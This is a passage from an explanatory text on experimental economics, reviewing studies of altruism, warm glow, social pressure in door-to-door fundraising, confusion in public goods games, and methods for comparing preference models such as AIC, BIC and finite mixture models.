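Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues needed to control what everyone else gave, which they could not have done with a large charity. They worked with a chapter of the American Red Cross and paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had burned. The student could pay for books for the child, a foundation gave a fixed amount, and nobody else gave the child any books. Each student made six decisions, and the researchers carried out one of them.

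| Foundation's gift rises | Student's money falls | Crowd-out | Crowd-out, allowing for students who gave nothing or everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $4 to $10 | From $46 to $40 | 94% | 97% |
| From $28 to $34 | From $46 to $40 | 77% | 82% |

If the researchers had used only the smaller gifts, they would have found no significant departure from pure altruism, but with only the larger gifts they would have rejected it. A mixture of altruism and warm glow predicts the fall in crowd-out between the two levels, though the evidence for the fall is fairly weak (p = 0.07). The evidence is stronger when the foundation's gift rose at no cost to the student. Students then cut their own gifts by 64 cents per extra dollar at the low level and 42 cents at the high level (p = 0.013).

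Fitting the formula to everyone together gave an m of 0.594 and an n of 0.021, so warm glow made up only about 3% of the total weight on giving. By their individual estimates, 37 of the 85 people were pure altruists, 33 had both motives and 8 gave only for warm glow. The other seven gave everything, nothing or nearly everything so consistently that the formula could not be fitted to them. These individual classifications are rough because each person made only six decisions.

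The formula assumes that each further dollar given adds less warm glow than the last. Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, studied a real fundraiser that varied the incentive to give and found this pattern among participants who named warm glow as their main motive.

In Crumpler and Grossman's design G never changes, so only x and g matter. Under the same formula, someone with the average weights from the book experiment would pass about 5% of her money, but the students in their experiment passed 21%. A minority with strong warm glow could account for some of the gap, and kindness towards the experimenter probably accounts for some of the rest.

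Public goods experiments have produced a similar disagreement. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey found strong evidence of warm glow and no significant altruism, while Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Susan Laury found altruism that warm glow could not explain. Crumpler and Grossman suggest that differences in design partly explain the disagreement. Palfrey and Prisbrey varied the personal cost of contributing over a much wider range, which may have revealed more of the behaviour that depends on that cost.

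The book experiment was unusually likely to detect altruism because the child had no other donors. According to Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, once others had given more than about $62, only warm glow would motivate the average student to give another dollar. Most charities have received far more than that. David Ribar and Mark Wilhelm used this idea to explain why government grants seem to displace so little private giving. One review of field studies put the displacement at between half a cent and 35 cents per dollar of grants, compared with 70 cents or more in many laboratory experiments. Ribar and Wilhelm's explanation doesn't cover the studies in which grants increased private giving, but it implies that the same woman could look like an altruist when she buys a child books and like a warm-glow giver when she writes a cheque to a famous charity. A value learner that saw only the cheque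 could wrongly infer that she doesn't care what her money achieves.

### Choosing not to know

If people give because they care what happens to the recipient, they should want to know how their choice affects that person. Kuang, Dana and Weber tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* with a game in which a dictator could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or choose $5 for each. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74% chose $5 each. Under fixed weights, that choice requires a β of at least 1/5.

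In another version, dictators saw only their own payoffs. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, taking $6 would leave the recipient with $5. Dictators could click a button to find out which, for free. When the payoffs were the same as before, only 37.5% chose the fair option.

Fixed weights can't explain this. A dictator with a β of 0.3 should click, choose $5 each if her interests conflict with the recipient's, and take the $6 if they don't. If she doesn't click, the recipient gets $3 on average whichever option she picks, so she might as well take the $6. Many people seem to have preferred that position. They chose the fair option when they could see that the alternative was unfair, but didn't click to find out whether it was.

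The percentages come from small groups, 14 of 19 dictators and 6 of 16. But *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, where the experimenters could not link choices to people. That makes it less likely that the dictators were only trying to impress the experimenters. If they were protecting an image, it was probably their self-image.

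Later experiments show a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and co-authors, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. When participants received the information automatically, 57% of their choices were altruistic, compared with 41% when they could avoid it. About 40% of participants did not look. How often people look depends heavily on the setting. In a close copy of the original design by Jo Thori Lind and colleagues, up to 78% of dictators looked, and their choices were no more selfish than usual.

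Not clicking a button is also weak evidence of a motive, since people fail to click for many reasons. Zachary Grossman varied what happened if dictators did nothing. When they had to click to see the recipient's payoffs, 45% remained ignorant, compared with 25% when they had to click either to see them or not to, and only 3% when they had to click to avoid seeing them. Some of the original avoidance was therefore inertia. But self-image could also produce this pattern, because not having looked is easier to excuse than having asked not to see.

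Christine Exley and Judd Kessler separated these explanations by removing the selfish temptation for some participants. These impartial allocators divided money between other people and received none themselves. They had no selfish choice to excuse and so nothing to gain from staying ignorant, but many still avoided the information. Self-image could explain only the amount by which ordinary dictators avoided it more often, which was less than half of the dictators' total avoidance.

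The subtraction may understate the role of self-image, because impartial allocators have less at stake and so may pay less attention. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat every unclicked button as self-deception, since some people who don't look may be inattentive, incurious or in a hurry.

### Hiding behind chance

Social image requires an observer who can work out what the giver did. In an experiment published in 2009, James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim made this progressively harder. A dictator divided $20, but with a known probability, chance would override the decision and give the recipient a small fixed amount. The recipient saw how much money arrived but not whether the dictator or chance had chosen it.

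Suppose the fixed amount is zero. If chance never intervenes, a recipient who gets nothing knows that the dictator was selfish. If it intervenes 75% of the time, the recipient will usually blame bad luck. Whenever the dictator's decision counts, it affects both people's payoffs in the same way in either case, so a payoff-based model predicts no change in behaviour. In the image model, a selfish choice does less damage to the dictator's reputation when chance often intervenes.

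As chance became more likely to intervene, fewer dictators split the money equally and more gave nothing. When Andreoni and Bernheim ran a version in which chance gave the recipient $1, dictators clustered at giving $1 rather than nothing. This is especially strong evidence of image concern, because someone who wanted only money would have kept that dollar too, but these dictators gave it up to make their choice look like the result of chance.

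The experiment does not show that dictators who still split equally did not care about their image. Some may have cared about their opinion of themselves, and a random device cannot hide their choice from them. The experiment also does not show whether the others wanted to look good or to spare the recipient the feeling of having met a selfish person.

### Avoiding the request altogether

In the exit experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, people decided how much to give before they learned that they could leave. Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let people choose beforehand whether to enter a dictator game or avoid it and keep a payment for themselves. If someone avoided the game, the other person never learned that there might have been one.

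Many people who shared when they had to play the game opted out when they could. The researchers called them reluctant sharers. Paying people more to enter brought some back, but they tended to be the ones who shared least, so generosity did not rise in proportion to the number of players.

The ordinary dictator game measures what people do after someone has put them in a position to give. Outside the laboratory, people can avoid being asked by crossing the street, ignoring the phone or pretending not to be at home. If generous people seek out chances to give and reluctant people avoid them, the average gift in a game that nobody can refuse may be a poor guide to how much either group gives in everyday life.

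### An announced knock at the door

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) used the same idea in a real fundraising drive. In 2008, solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some collected for a well-known local children's hospital, and others for a hazard research centre in North Carolina that few residents had heard of.

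One group of households got no warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and solicitors did not knock if the box was ticked.

Someone who wants to give would try to be at home, because the visit makes giving easy, while someone who gives only because refusing is unpleasant would try to be out. The researchers included both possibilities in one model, in which donors get some satisfaction from giving but feel discomfort if they give little or nothing while the solicitor is present. People who are not at the door avoid that discomfort.

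| | If people give only because they want to | If social pressure dominates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share opening the door after a plain flyer | Rises | Falls | Fell by 4 percentage points, from 41% |
| The same, with the box | As with the plain flyer | Falls further | Fell by 10 points |
| Share giving after a plain flyer | Rises | Falls | Hardly changed |
| The same, with the box | As with the plain flyer | Falls further | Fell by about 2 points, from 7% for the hospital and 5% for the centre |
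| Gifts by post or online | Some | None | One gift of $25 |

With the plain flyer, fewer people answered the door, but the number of gifts did not fall. One explanation is that the flyer drew in willing givers and drove away about as many reluctant ones, along with people who would have refused. The box made it easier to avoid the visit, and gifts fell. Nearly all of the drop came from gifts of $10 or less, which fell by about half. Larger gifts hardly changed, as one would expect if people who give only to escape an awkward moment give small amounts.

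The result for giving is less certain than the result for opening the door. In the raw figures, more households gave to the hospital when the flyer had a box (7.9%) than when there was no flyer (6.8%). A drop in giving appears only when the researchers compare visits by the same solicitor on the same day, which they had to do because they did not run every treatment in every period. The adjusted drop is statistically significant for the two charities together but not for the hospital alone.

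People might also avoid solicitors for reasons unrelated to pressure. An unusual flyer could make a charity look suspicious, but that should have reduced large gifts too, and they did not fall. People may dislike spending time on the doorstep even if they want to help, but then some of them should have sent money another way, and only one household did. A warm glow that people feel only when they give in person would also explain why so few sent money. Image concern is harder to rule out, and is close to what the researchers mean by social pressure. They point out that about a tenth of households ticked the box, which the solicitor and perhaps the neighbours could see. These households apparently found a visible tick less embarrassing than refusing face to face.

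The design does not separate altruism from warm glow. In this study, a person who "wants to give" may be motivated by altruism, warm glow or enjoyment of the prestige.

### What the visit was worth to the household

To measure social pressure in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how much people will change their plans for a given amount of money, so they approached about 11,900 other households with a survey that took five or ten minutes and paid nothing, $5 or $10. Some of these households also got flyers. More people answered the door when the survey paid more or was shorter.

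Combining the two experiments, the researchers estimated that each dollar at stake changed a person's chance of answering by about 4 percentage points, provided the person had noticed the flyer. They also estimated that refusing the hospital was as unpleasant as losing $3.75, compared with $1.44 for the research centre and $6.20 for the survey. People who noticed the flyer and would refuse the hospital would therefore be about 15 points less likely to answer. Only about a third of households noticed and remembered the flyer, so the average effect on people who would refuse is about 5 points.

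About three-quarters of households did not want to give to either charity. Of those who gave to the hospital, an estimated 75% would have given something without pressure, but only 52% were glad of the visit. The figures differ because pressure also makes willing donors give more than they would like.

Two hypothetical donors, Jonas and Kate, show how this works. In the researchers' model, the value of a visit from the hospital's solicitor depends on

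U = v·ln(10.6 + g) − g − 0.375·max(10 − g, 0)

where v is how much the donor values giving and g is the gift in dollars. The last term is social pressure. It costs the donor 37.5 cents for every dollar by which the gift falls short of $10, which makes $3.75 for a refusal. Jonas has a v of 13 and Kate has a v of 20.

| | Jonas | Kate |
|---|---|---|
| Gift without social pressure | $2.40 | $9.40 |
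| Gift with social pressure | $10 | $10 |
| Effect of the visit, compared with nobody calling | About $1.40 worse off | About $3.30 better off |

Both give $10. Jonas loses by it, although refusing would have cost him more, while Kate gains. The same donation can therefore leave a donor better or worse off depending on the motive, and a value learner that saw only the two donations could not tell which had happened. It could tell from the flyer, because Jonas would tick the box and Kate would try to be at home. (What an AI system should do when it suspects that a person is in Jonas's position is a separate question.)

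Adding up everyone the solicitors approached, including people who were out, gives these estimates for the hospital:

| Average per household | No flyer | Plain flyer | Flyer with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the household's welfare | −$1.10 | −$0.95 | −$0.56 |
| Money raised | $0.72 | $0.86 | $0.81 |
| Money raised after the solicitors' pay | $0.24 | $0.25 | $0.29 |

Without a flyer, each dollar the hospital raised after expenses would have to do about $4.50 worth of good to make up for the discomfort of being asked at the door. For the research centre, the average loss was $0.44 per household, and the drive cost more than it raised. The more popular charity did more harm to the people its solicitors visited, because people found it harder to refuse.

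DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that the box could benefit both sides by halving households' losses and slightly increasing what the charity keeps. The benefit to the charity is a prediction of the model. In the data for the two charities together, the box reduced giving by about 30 cents per household, though that estimate is imprecise. The benefit to households is better supported, because the box lets people who dislike the visit avoid it with almost no effort.

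The size of the losses also depends on assumptions. Assuming a different distribution of altruism across households shrank the estimated loss for the hospital from $1.10 to $0.70. The hospital loss remained in every version the researchers tried, but the estimate for the research centre is too imprecise to rule out zero. A model without social pressure fitted the data far worse.

These results may not apply to most charitable giving. Local residents in a survey reported giving an average, with very large amounts capped, of $26 a year at the door, $115 by post and $295 through other channels such as employers and friends. Someone who resents being asked at the door may give willingly to a cause they chose themselves.

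The welfare estimates also depend on when a person's wishes count. The researchers inferred what people wanted from how they responded to the flyer. Their model therefore treats someone who dreads the visit when reading the flyer as worse off, even if that person enjoys giving once the solicitor is at the door.

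## Separating preferences from mistakes

People who give money to a door-to-door fundraiser know what they are giving away, but players in a public goods game have to work out that putting a token in the common pot raises the group's earnings while lowering their own. A player who misses this may contribute in the hope of earning more.

Such mistakes push contributions up rather than averaging out. A selfish player who understands the game contributes nothing, the minimum possible, so every error by a selfish player raises contributions. *Children's Altruism* points out that experimenters then count any mistake as altruism. To measure the mistakes, some researchers have changed the game so that kindness can achieve nothing, and recorded how much people still contribute.

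### Paying people by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, recruited 120 people from economics classes and put 40 in each of three conditions. They played ten rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed every round. Each player had 60 tokens per round. Players earned one cent for each token they kept, and everyone in the group earned half a cent for each token contributed.

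- In the regular condition, players received what they earned.
- In the rank condition, the highest earner in each group received 95 cents, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents in order of earnings.
- In the rank-information condition, players learned their rank but received what they earned.

The five rank payments add up to $4 whatever the players do, so contributing can't make the group richer, and contributing nothing is still the best way to earn money. Andreoni therefore treated contributions in the rank condition as confusion. He added the rank-information condition because telling people their rank might change their behaviour by itself, either by making the incentives clearer or by making people more competitive.

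| Condition | Average share of tokens contributed | Contributed something in round 1 | In round 10 | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 44% | 80% | 55% | 72% |
| Rank information | 23% | 90% | 35% | 57% |
| Rank | 13% | 65% | 7.5% | 25.5% |

In an average regular round, 72% of people contributed something. Andreoni attributed 25.5 percentage points of this to confusion, because 25.5% contributed even when he paid by rank. He attributed another 31 points to kindness, based on the difference between the rank-information and rank conditions. The remaining 15.5 points could be either. Confusion accounts for between 33% and 57% of cooperation, depending on how one classifies them.

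Confusion explained 81% of cooperation in the first round but 14% in the last. Kindness grew until about the middle of the game and then declined. Andreoni suggests that people who understood the incentives tried to cooperate at first, then gave up when others did not cooperate.

This design can overstate confusion. One player in the rank condition understood the game but switched to contributing everything, to "give others a chance", and so counts as confused. Rank payments are also harder to understand than ordinary ones. The design could also understate confusion, because a contest might make people think harder about how to win than they would in a regular game.

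### Replacing partners with computers

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) instead replaced the other people in some groups with computers. Of the 52 students, 20 played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, and 32 each played with three computers. The researchers told these 32 that the computers' contributions were already set, and showed them the total before each decision. A student's contribution therefore couldn't benefit anyone else in the group or affect what the computers contributed.

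Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6% when they played with computers. If confusion was equally common in both conditions, it explains 54% of the contributions in the game with people.

The other 46% is not necessarily kindness. Because the groups stayed together, a selfish player who understood the game might contribute early to encourage the others to keep contributing. Some players may also have had social motives for contributing to computers, such as saving the experimenter money or not wanting to appear greedy. However, Houser and Kurzban think their design probably understates confusion, since the incentives may be easier to see when the partners are computers.

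The two experiments support different explanations of why contributions fall over time. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, contributions fell from 46% of tokens in the first round to 14% in the last when people played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with other people. The difference between the two conditions, which measures the social part of contributions, rose from 16% of tokens to 37%. Houser and Kurzban therefore attribute the whole decline to people becoming less confused. They found little sign of the frustrated kindness that Andreoni described.

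Later work has not settled this. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information players needed to understand the game. They found that learning under those conditions explained 41% of the change in contributions, which they regard as a lower bound. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), which also limited what players knew, concluded that simple learning could not produce the full pattern. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) found the steepest declines when people could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see others' contributions.

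### Conditional cooperation with nobody to cooperate with

Many people contribute more when others do, and economists call them conditional cooperators. To identify them, researchers use the strategy method, in which each player states in advance how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Around 60% of people contribute more as that average rises. Inequality aversion can explain this, because a player who keeps everything while the others contribute ends up ahead of them.

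In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had 72 people do this task with three computers that contributed at random. Each player had 20 units and got back 0.4 for each unit contributed, so players earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever the computers did. ZME Science reported that 36 people were conditional cooperators, 15 always contributed nothing, and 21 followed some other pattern. These proportions are close to those in games with people. Taken at face value, this means that fairness explains none of the conditional cooperation in those games. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that an earlier computer experiment also found about 50% conditional cooperators, and that the conditional cooperators in the 2016 study misunderstood the game more often than the free riders did.

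The 2016 study compared its participants' strategy-method results with those of different people in earlier experiments. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had each of 845 participants in Lausanne complete the task once with people and once with computers.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
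| Always contributed nothing | 10% | 17% |
| Other patterns | 15% | 15% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Contributions to computers were 89% as large as contributions to people. A fair-minded person who understood the game should cooperate conditionally with people and give computers nothing, but only 7% of participants did both. Among participants whose form was already filled in with zeros, 70% still changed it to contribute something to the computers.

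The 7% figure probably underestimates how many people care about fairness. It excludes anyone who gave computers less than they gave people but more than nothing, and such a person could be both fair-minded and somewhat confused. Only 24% of those who cooperated with people gave identical answers for computers in all 21 cases. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, used a wider range of incentives, which helps distinguish people who respond to the payoffs from those who simply copy the number in the question. They identified a quarter of participants as a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators.

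### Habit as an alternative to confusion

People may also treat computers socially out of habit. Someone who has always matched other people's contributions may keep doing so with computers, even if she understands the payoffs. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*, found that participants who said they had treated the computers like people also gave them more. But a confused player who bases her contribution on everyone else's could also say she treated the computers like people.

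Burton-Chellew and colleagues reply that their participants saw only dry instructions, with no lifelike face or voice to trigger a social response. They add that if habits misfire with computers, they may also misfire with anonymous strangers people will never meet again, so contributions would be a poor measure of preferences either way. This is a reasonable criticism of laboratory measurement, but which explanation is right matters a great deal outside the laboratory, because a habit of matching others would affect how people treat their neighbours, while a misunderstanding of an experimenter's payoff rule would not.

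What happens to the computer's earnings also matters. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviewed the instructions in experiments on cooperation with machines and found large differences in how researchers handled the machines' payoffs. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* explains that in some studies a real person collects these payoffs. A gift to the machine could then be ordinary generosity. Burton-Chellew and colleagues ruled this out by telling participants that their decisions would affect only their own earnings.

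### The dispute over training

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to remove confusion by training people first. In two experiments, participants had to answer ten control questions correctly before they could play. The researchers then asked how much a player should contribute to maximise their own earnings if the rest of the group had contributed 30 units. Only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other got this wrong.

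These trained participants contributed significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial when people play with each other. They suggest that participants who still contributed to computers were mainly following social norms.

Two critical letters followed in the same journal. In one, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that Wang's second experiment also included the comprehension question from 2016, which asks whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but 74% of the trained participants answered incorrectly. They may have thought that their own contribution could influence the others' in the same round. The question is also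 easy to misread, because a player's earnings do depend on what the others contribute. Strømland and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from an earlier study of 2,042 people, about 40% of whom got a question much like Wang's own wrong after passing a quiz.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) argue that Wang's team could not show that training had removed the confusion because they had no comparison group with less training. They also see the substantial contributions to computers as a sign that confusion remained.

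Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, varied whether participants received an explicit explanation of which choices would maximise their own income and the group's. If people contributed because they didn't know how to make money, the explanation should have reduced contributions, but it had no significant effect. This is some of the best evidence against the confusion hypothesis, though the explanation would also have had no effect if participants ignored it.

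Wang and colleagues replied to both letters that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for new experiments, but it doesn't help us measure how much confusion there was in the old ones. Their own results support only the claim that confusion does not explain all cooperation, which is narrower than the claim in their title. Burton-Chellew and colleagues would not dispute the narrower claim, since they explicitly decline to rule out social preferences.

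### How a selfish person can look generous

People can understand the rules perfectly and still choose imprecisely. Suppose that Leo, who is selfish, can either keep $10 or split it equally with a stranger. If he picks at random, he gives $5 half the time. His average gift is $2.50, or 25% of the money, slightly more than the 20% or so that people give on average in dictator games.

Even a more careful Leo would look fairly generous. Under the logit rule with a precision of 0.2 per dollar, he would keep everything about 73% of the time and give away 13% on average. One way to tell his mistakes from real generosity is to repeat the choice. A hundred people like the random Leo, each choosing once, would look much like fifty selfish people and fifty who prefer equal splits. If everyone chose again, the people with real preferences would mostly repeat their choices, while the Leos would often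 switch.

Random mistakes can also look like inequality aversion. Suppose Leo makes the wrong choice one time in five:

| Choice (own, other) | What Leo wants | What his mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 9) or (4, 4) | (5, 9) | α below −1/4 |
| (6, 1) or (5, 5) | (6, 1) | β above 1/5 |
| (5, 5) or (4, 9) | (5, 5) | α above 1/5 |

In the first choice, someone with fixed weights values (5, 9) at 5 + 4α, so they would prefer (4, 4) only if their α is below −1/4, meaning they resent being behind. In the last choice, they value (4, 9) at 4 + 5α, so they would prefer it to (5, 5) only if their α is above 1/5, meaning they are generous even to someone better off.

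An experimenter who asked only the first two questions would see Leo pay for equality 20% of the time, whether behind or ahead. The last question helps because equality is the profitable option there, so an inequality-averse person has no reason to reject it, but Leo sometimes does by mistake. Kerschbamer's test includes both kinds of question.

Cognitive noise is economists' term for imprecision in how people perceive and process quantities such as payoffs. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) applies the idea to giving. This noise can bias estimates of people's preferences in a consistent direction, rather than just adding random error, because people who are unsure of a number may lean towards a typical value.

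The same misperception can make a mildly altruistic person look less altruistic than she is and a strongly altruistic person look more so. Suppose Mia is ahead of a stranger and can give up dollars that the experimenter multiplies, but she perceives the multiplier as halfway between its true value and 2. If her β is 0.25, she should give once the multiplier is above 3, but she waits until it is above 4, and an observer who assumes she perceives it correctly will infer a β of 0.2. If her β is 0.4, she should give once the multiplier is above 1.5, but she gives once it is above 1, and the observer will infer a β of 0.5.

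Researchers can try to estimate preferences and errors together, as Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) did for public goods games. But the estimates depend on the assumed form of the errors, because the two cannot be separated using behaviour alone.

### Which findings survive

Completely random choice is easy to rule out. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), contributions were not evenly spread over the possible amounts, and only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. These findings are much weaker evidence against other mistakes. People who misunderstand a game often think they understand it, and if many of them misunderstand it in the same way, their contributions will cluster.

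The evidence that people respond to the price of giving holds up well. Most of Andreoni and Miller's volunteers passed a consistency test that random choosers usually fail. Dictator games are also much simpler than public goods games, so participants have less to misunderstand. Random errors can still inflate the average gift, because dictators can usually err only by giving too much.

The evidence on intentions is even harder to explain as error, because responders rejected the same (8, 2) offer much more often when the proposer could have made a fairer one.

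Public goods experiments measure social motives much less reliably. The total contributed overstates these motives, perhaps by a factor of two, and we cannot treat the share of conditional cooperators as the share of people who care about fairness. The decline in contributions is not safe evidence of disappointed reciprocity either, because players learning how to earn more would produce the same decline.

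Changing the wording of a public goods game can also change how well people understand it. Fosgaard and Wengström report that confusion varies substantially with whether players give to the common pot or take from it. They also cite an experiment by Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler in which people contributed less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. No person benefited under either wording, so the drop is hard to explain as a loss of generosity. Some people may have contributed more under the investment wording because they expected a profit.

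## Comparing many models on the same choices

Most of the experiments so far were designed to set one motive against another. Researchers can also collect many different choices, fit many utility functions to them and see which one describes the data best. But a flexible formula always matches past choices at least as well as a simpler version of itself, because it can fit people's mistakes along with their preferences.

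### Charging for flexibility

The usual starting point is the likelihood, L. This is the probability that a model, with its parameters set as favourably as possible, gives to all the choices people actually made. Researchers then add a charge for every parameter they were free to adjust. The two standard formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

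AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

BIC = K ln n − 2 ln L

K is the number of free parameters, n is the number of choices, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. BIC's penalty for each parameter is larger than AIC's when there are at least eight choices.

AIC and BIC can rank models differently. Suppose a one-parameter model gives each of 100 observed choices a probability of 0.70, and a four-parameter model gives each a probability of 0.73. The four-parameter model has the lower, and so better, AIC (70.9 against 73.3), but the one-parameter model has the lower BIC (75.9 against 81.4).

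A more direct check is out-of-sample prediction, in which researchers fit a model to some of the choices and use it to predict the rest. Parameters that only captured noise make these predictions worse. But if all the choices come from the same game, researchers learn little about how well the model would predict choices in a different one.

Researchers can also test the selection procedure. In a model recovery test, they simulate choices from a known model, run the whole comparison on the simulated data, and check whether that model ranks first.

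### Six models and 96 students

*Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2017) compared six models on the choices of 96 students in Zurich. In the game, one player moved first and the other responded. Each got 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected, while a lone defector got 50 and the partner got 5. Every student chose a first move and a response to each possible first move. They also estimated how often other people would cooperate in response to each first move, and earned more for accurate estimates.

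These estimates matter because even a selfish person may cooperate when moving first. A selfish first mover cooperates when 5 + 25p is at least 10 + 40q, where p is the chance of a cooperative response to cooperation and q is the chance of a cooperative response to defection. The true rates were 47% and 16%, so cooperating earned slightly more on average. But students' beliefs varied with their own behaviour. Those who returned cooperation and punished defection expected 67% of others to return cooperation, while those who always defected expected 35%.

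The researchers first calculated each model's hit rate, the share of students whose choices the model could explain given what they believed. They then measured its hit area, the share of possible beliefs that the model could also have explained. Subtracting the hit area from the hit rate gives a score that the economists Reinhard Selten and Wilhelm Krischker proposed. Finally, the researchers fitted the models with a logit rule and compared their BIC scores.

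| Model | Free parameters | Hit rate | Hit area | Hit rate minus hit area | BIC, same parameters for everyone | BIC, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 393 | 316 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 398 | 323 |
| Inequality aversion (Fehr and Schmidt) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 361 | 263 |
| Social welfare (Charness and Rabin) | 2 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 371 | 208 |
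| Social welfare with reciprocity | 3 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 377 | 218 |
| Kantian morality (Alger and Weibull) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 398 | 289 |

(The hit rates and hit areas allow different parameters for eight groups of students. The column that subtracts one from the other allows only four groups, so it does not always equal the difference between the two columns before it.)

Four of the six models come first on at least one measure. Reciprocity and Kantian morality tie on the raw hit rate, and Kantian morality wins after subtracting the hit area. Inequality aversion has the best BIC if everyone has the same parameters. If there are four groups, the welfare model has the best BIC, but reciprocity has the best AIC. Miettinen and colleagues emphasise that the welfare and reciprocity models do well in most of the comparisons, which is fair. Even so, two people who each reported only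 one measure could name different clear winners from the same 96 students.

Some of these differences come from limits on the parameters. The researchers assumed that inequality-averse people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that people in the basic welfare model never put a negative weight on the other person's payoff. Without such limits, the two models are the same formula, which explains 95% of the students. The models therefore differ only in which signs and sizes the weights may have.

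### Why counting parameters is not enough

The Kantian model has only one parameter but the largest hit area. Thirty-three students cooperated as first movers, returned cooperation and punished defection. The model explains all of them if their degree of morality is at least 0.8, but it would have done so whatever beliefs about other people they had stated. Inequality aversion has two parameters and about half the hit area, because its predictions for these students depend on their beliefs.

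Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang developed a general way to measure this kind of flexibility. They generate many artificial data sets that obey only a few basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the model to each of them. A model's restrictiveness is

(average error of the fitted model) / (average error of a simple baseline)

on these artificial data. A score near zero means that the model could fit almost anything, so its success with real data is unimpressive. A score near one means that it rules out most of the behaviour that people might have shown.

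They combine this with completeness, how much of the predictable variation in real data the model captures. A good theory should score highly on both. They applied the method to models of risky choice and strategic play and found that some models with only a few parameters were very flexible.

### Letting motives work together

The sequential prisoner's dilemma gives each student only three decisions, and Miettinen and colleagues accept that richer games would separate the models better. Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger used prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games with varying payoffs, and again asked people what they expected others to do. These beliefs help to separate the motives, because a person who cares about who gets what has to consider what the other player will do, while the Kantian part of the formula does not depend on the other player's choice.

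They put Kantian morality and concern about payoffs into one formula instead of testing them against each other. Adding Kantian morality generally improved the fit, and people differed a good deal in how they combined the two motives. Comparing single-motive models could not have shown this, because a person with both motives fits each of those models poorly.

### Finding types without defining them first

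Miettinen and colleagues grouped students by the same choices that they then used the models to explain. A finite mixture model avoids this by estimating the groups and their preferences together. If there are two types, the likelihood of one person's choices is

L = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the two types in the population, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each type would make all of that person's choices.

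Suppose half of all people give 80% of the time and the other half give 10% of the time. Someone who gives in only the first three of four choices has a P₁ of 0.8³ × 0.2, or 0.1024, and a P₂ of 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.0009. The odds are more than 100 to 1 that this person belongs to the first type. Most people will be harder to classify, and the model gives them intermediate probabilities of belonging to each type.

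Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk applied this method to 174 students, who chose between pairs of payoffs in two sessions about three months apart. In some choices, the other person had previously been kind or unkind to them. The researchers found three types: strong altruists, moderate altruists (the largest group) and a minority who resented getting less than the other person but were otherwise selfish. They found no purely selfish type, and the types were stable between the sessions.

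Estimating two weights, two reciprocity parameters and a precision for each student would take 870 parameters, while three types need only 15, plus two population shares. The individual estimates predicted new choices only slightly better than the three types did. This is encouraging for anyone who has to predict a stranger's behaviour from a few observations.

### A search through 526 formulas

Stanley and colleagues searched much more widely. The 73 students in their study took turns choosing between two allocations and predicting each other's choices. Each of the four payoffs in a choice was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible choices. This variety separates motives that always go together when people divide a fixed sum.

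The setting was less suitable for measuring generosity towards strangers. The students received course credit instead of money and had eight seconds for each decision. They could also meet the same partner again, so some may have been generous or harsh with later rounds in mind.

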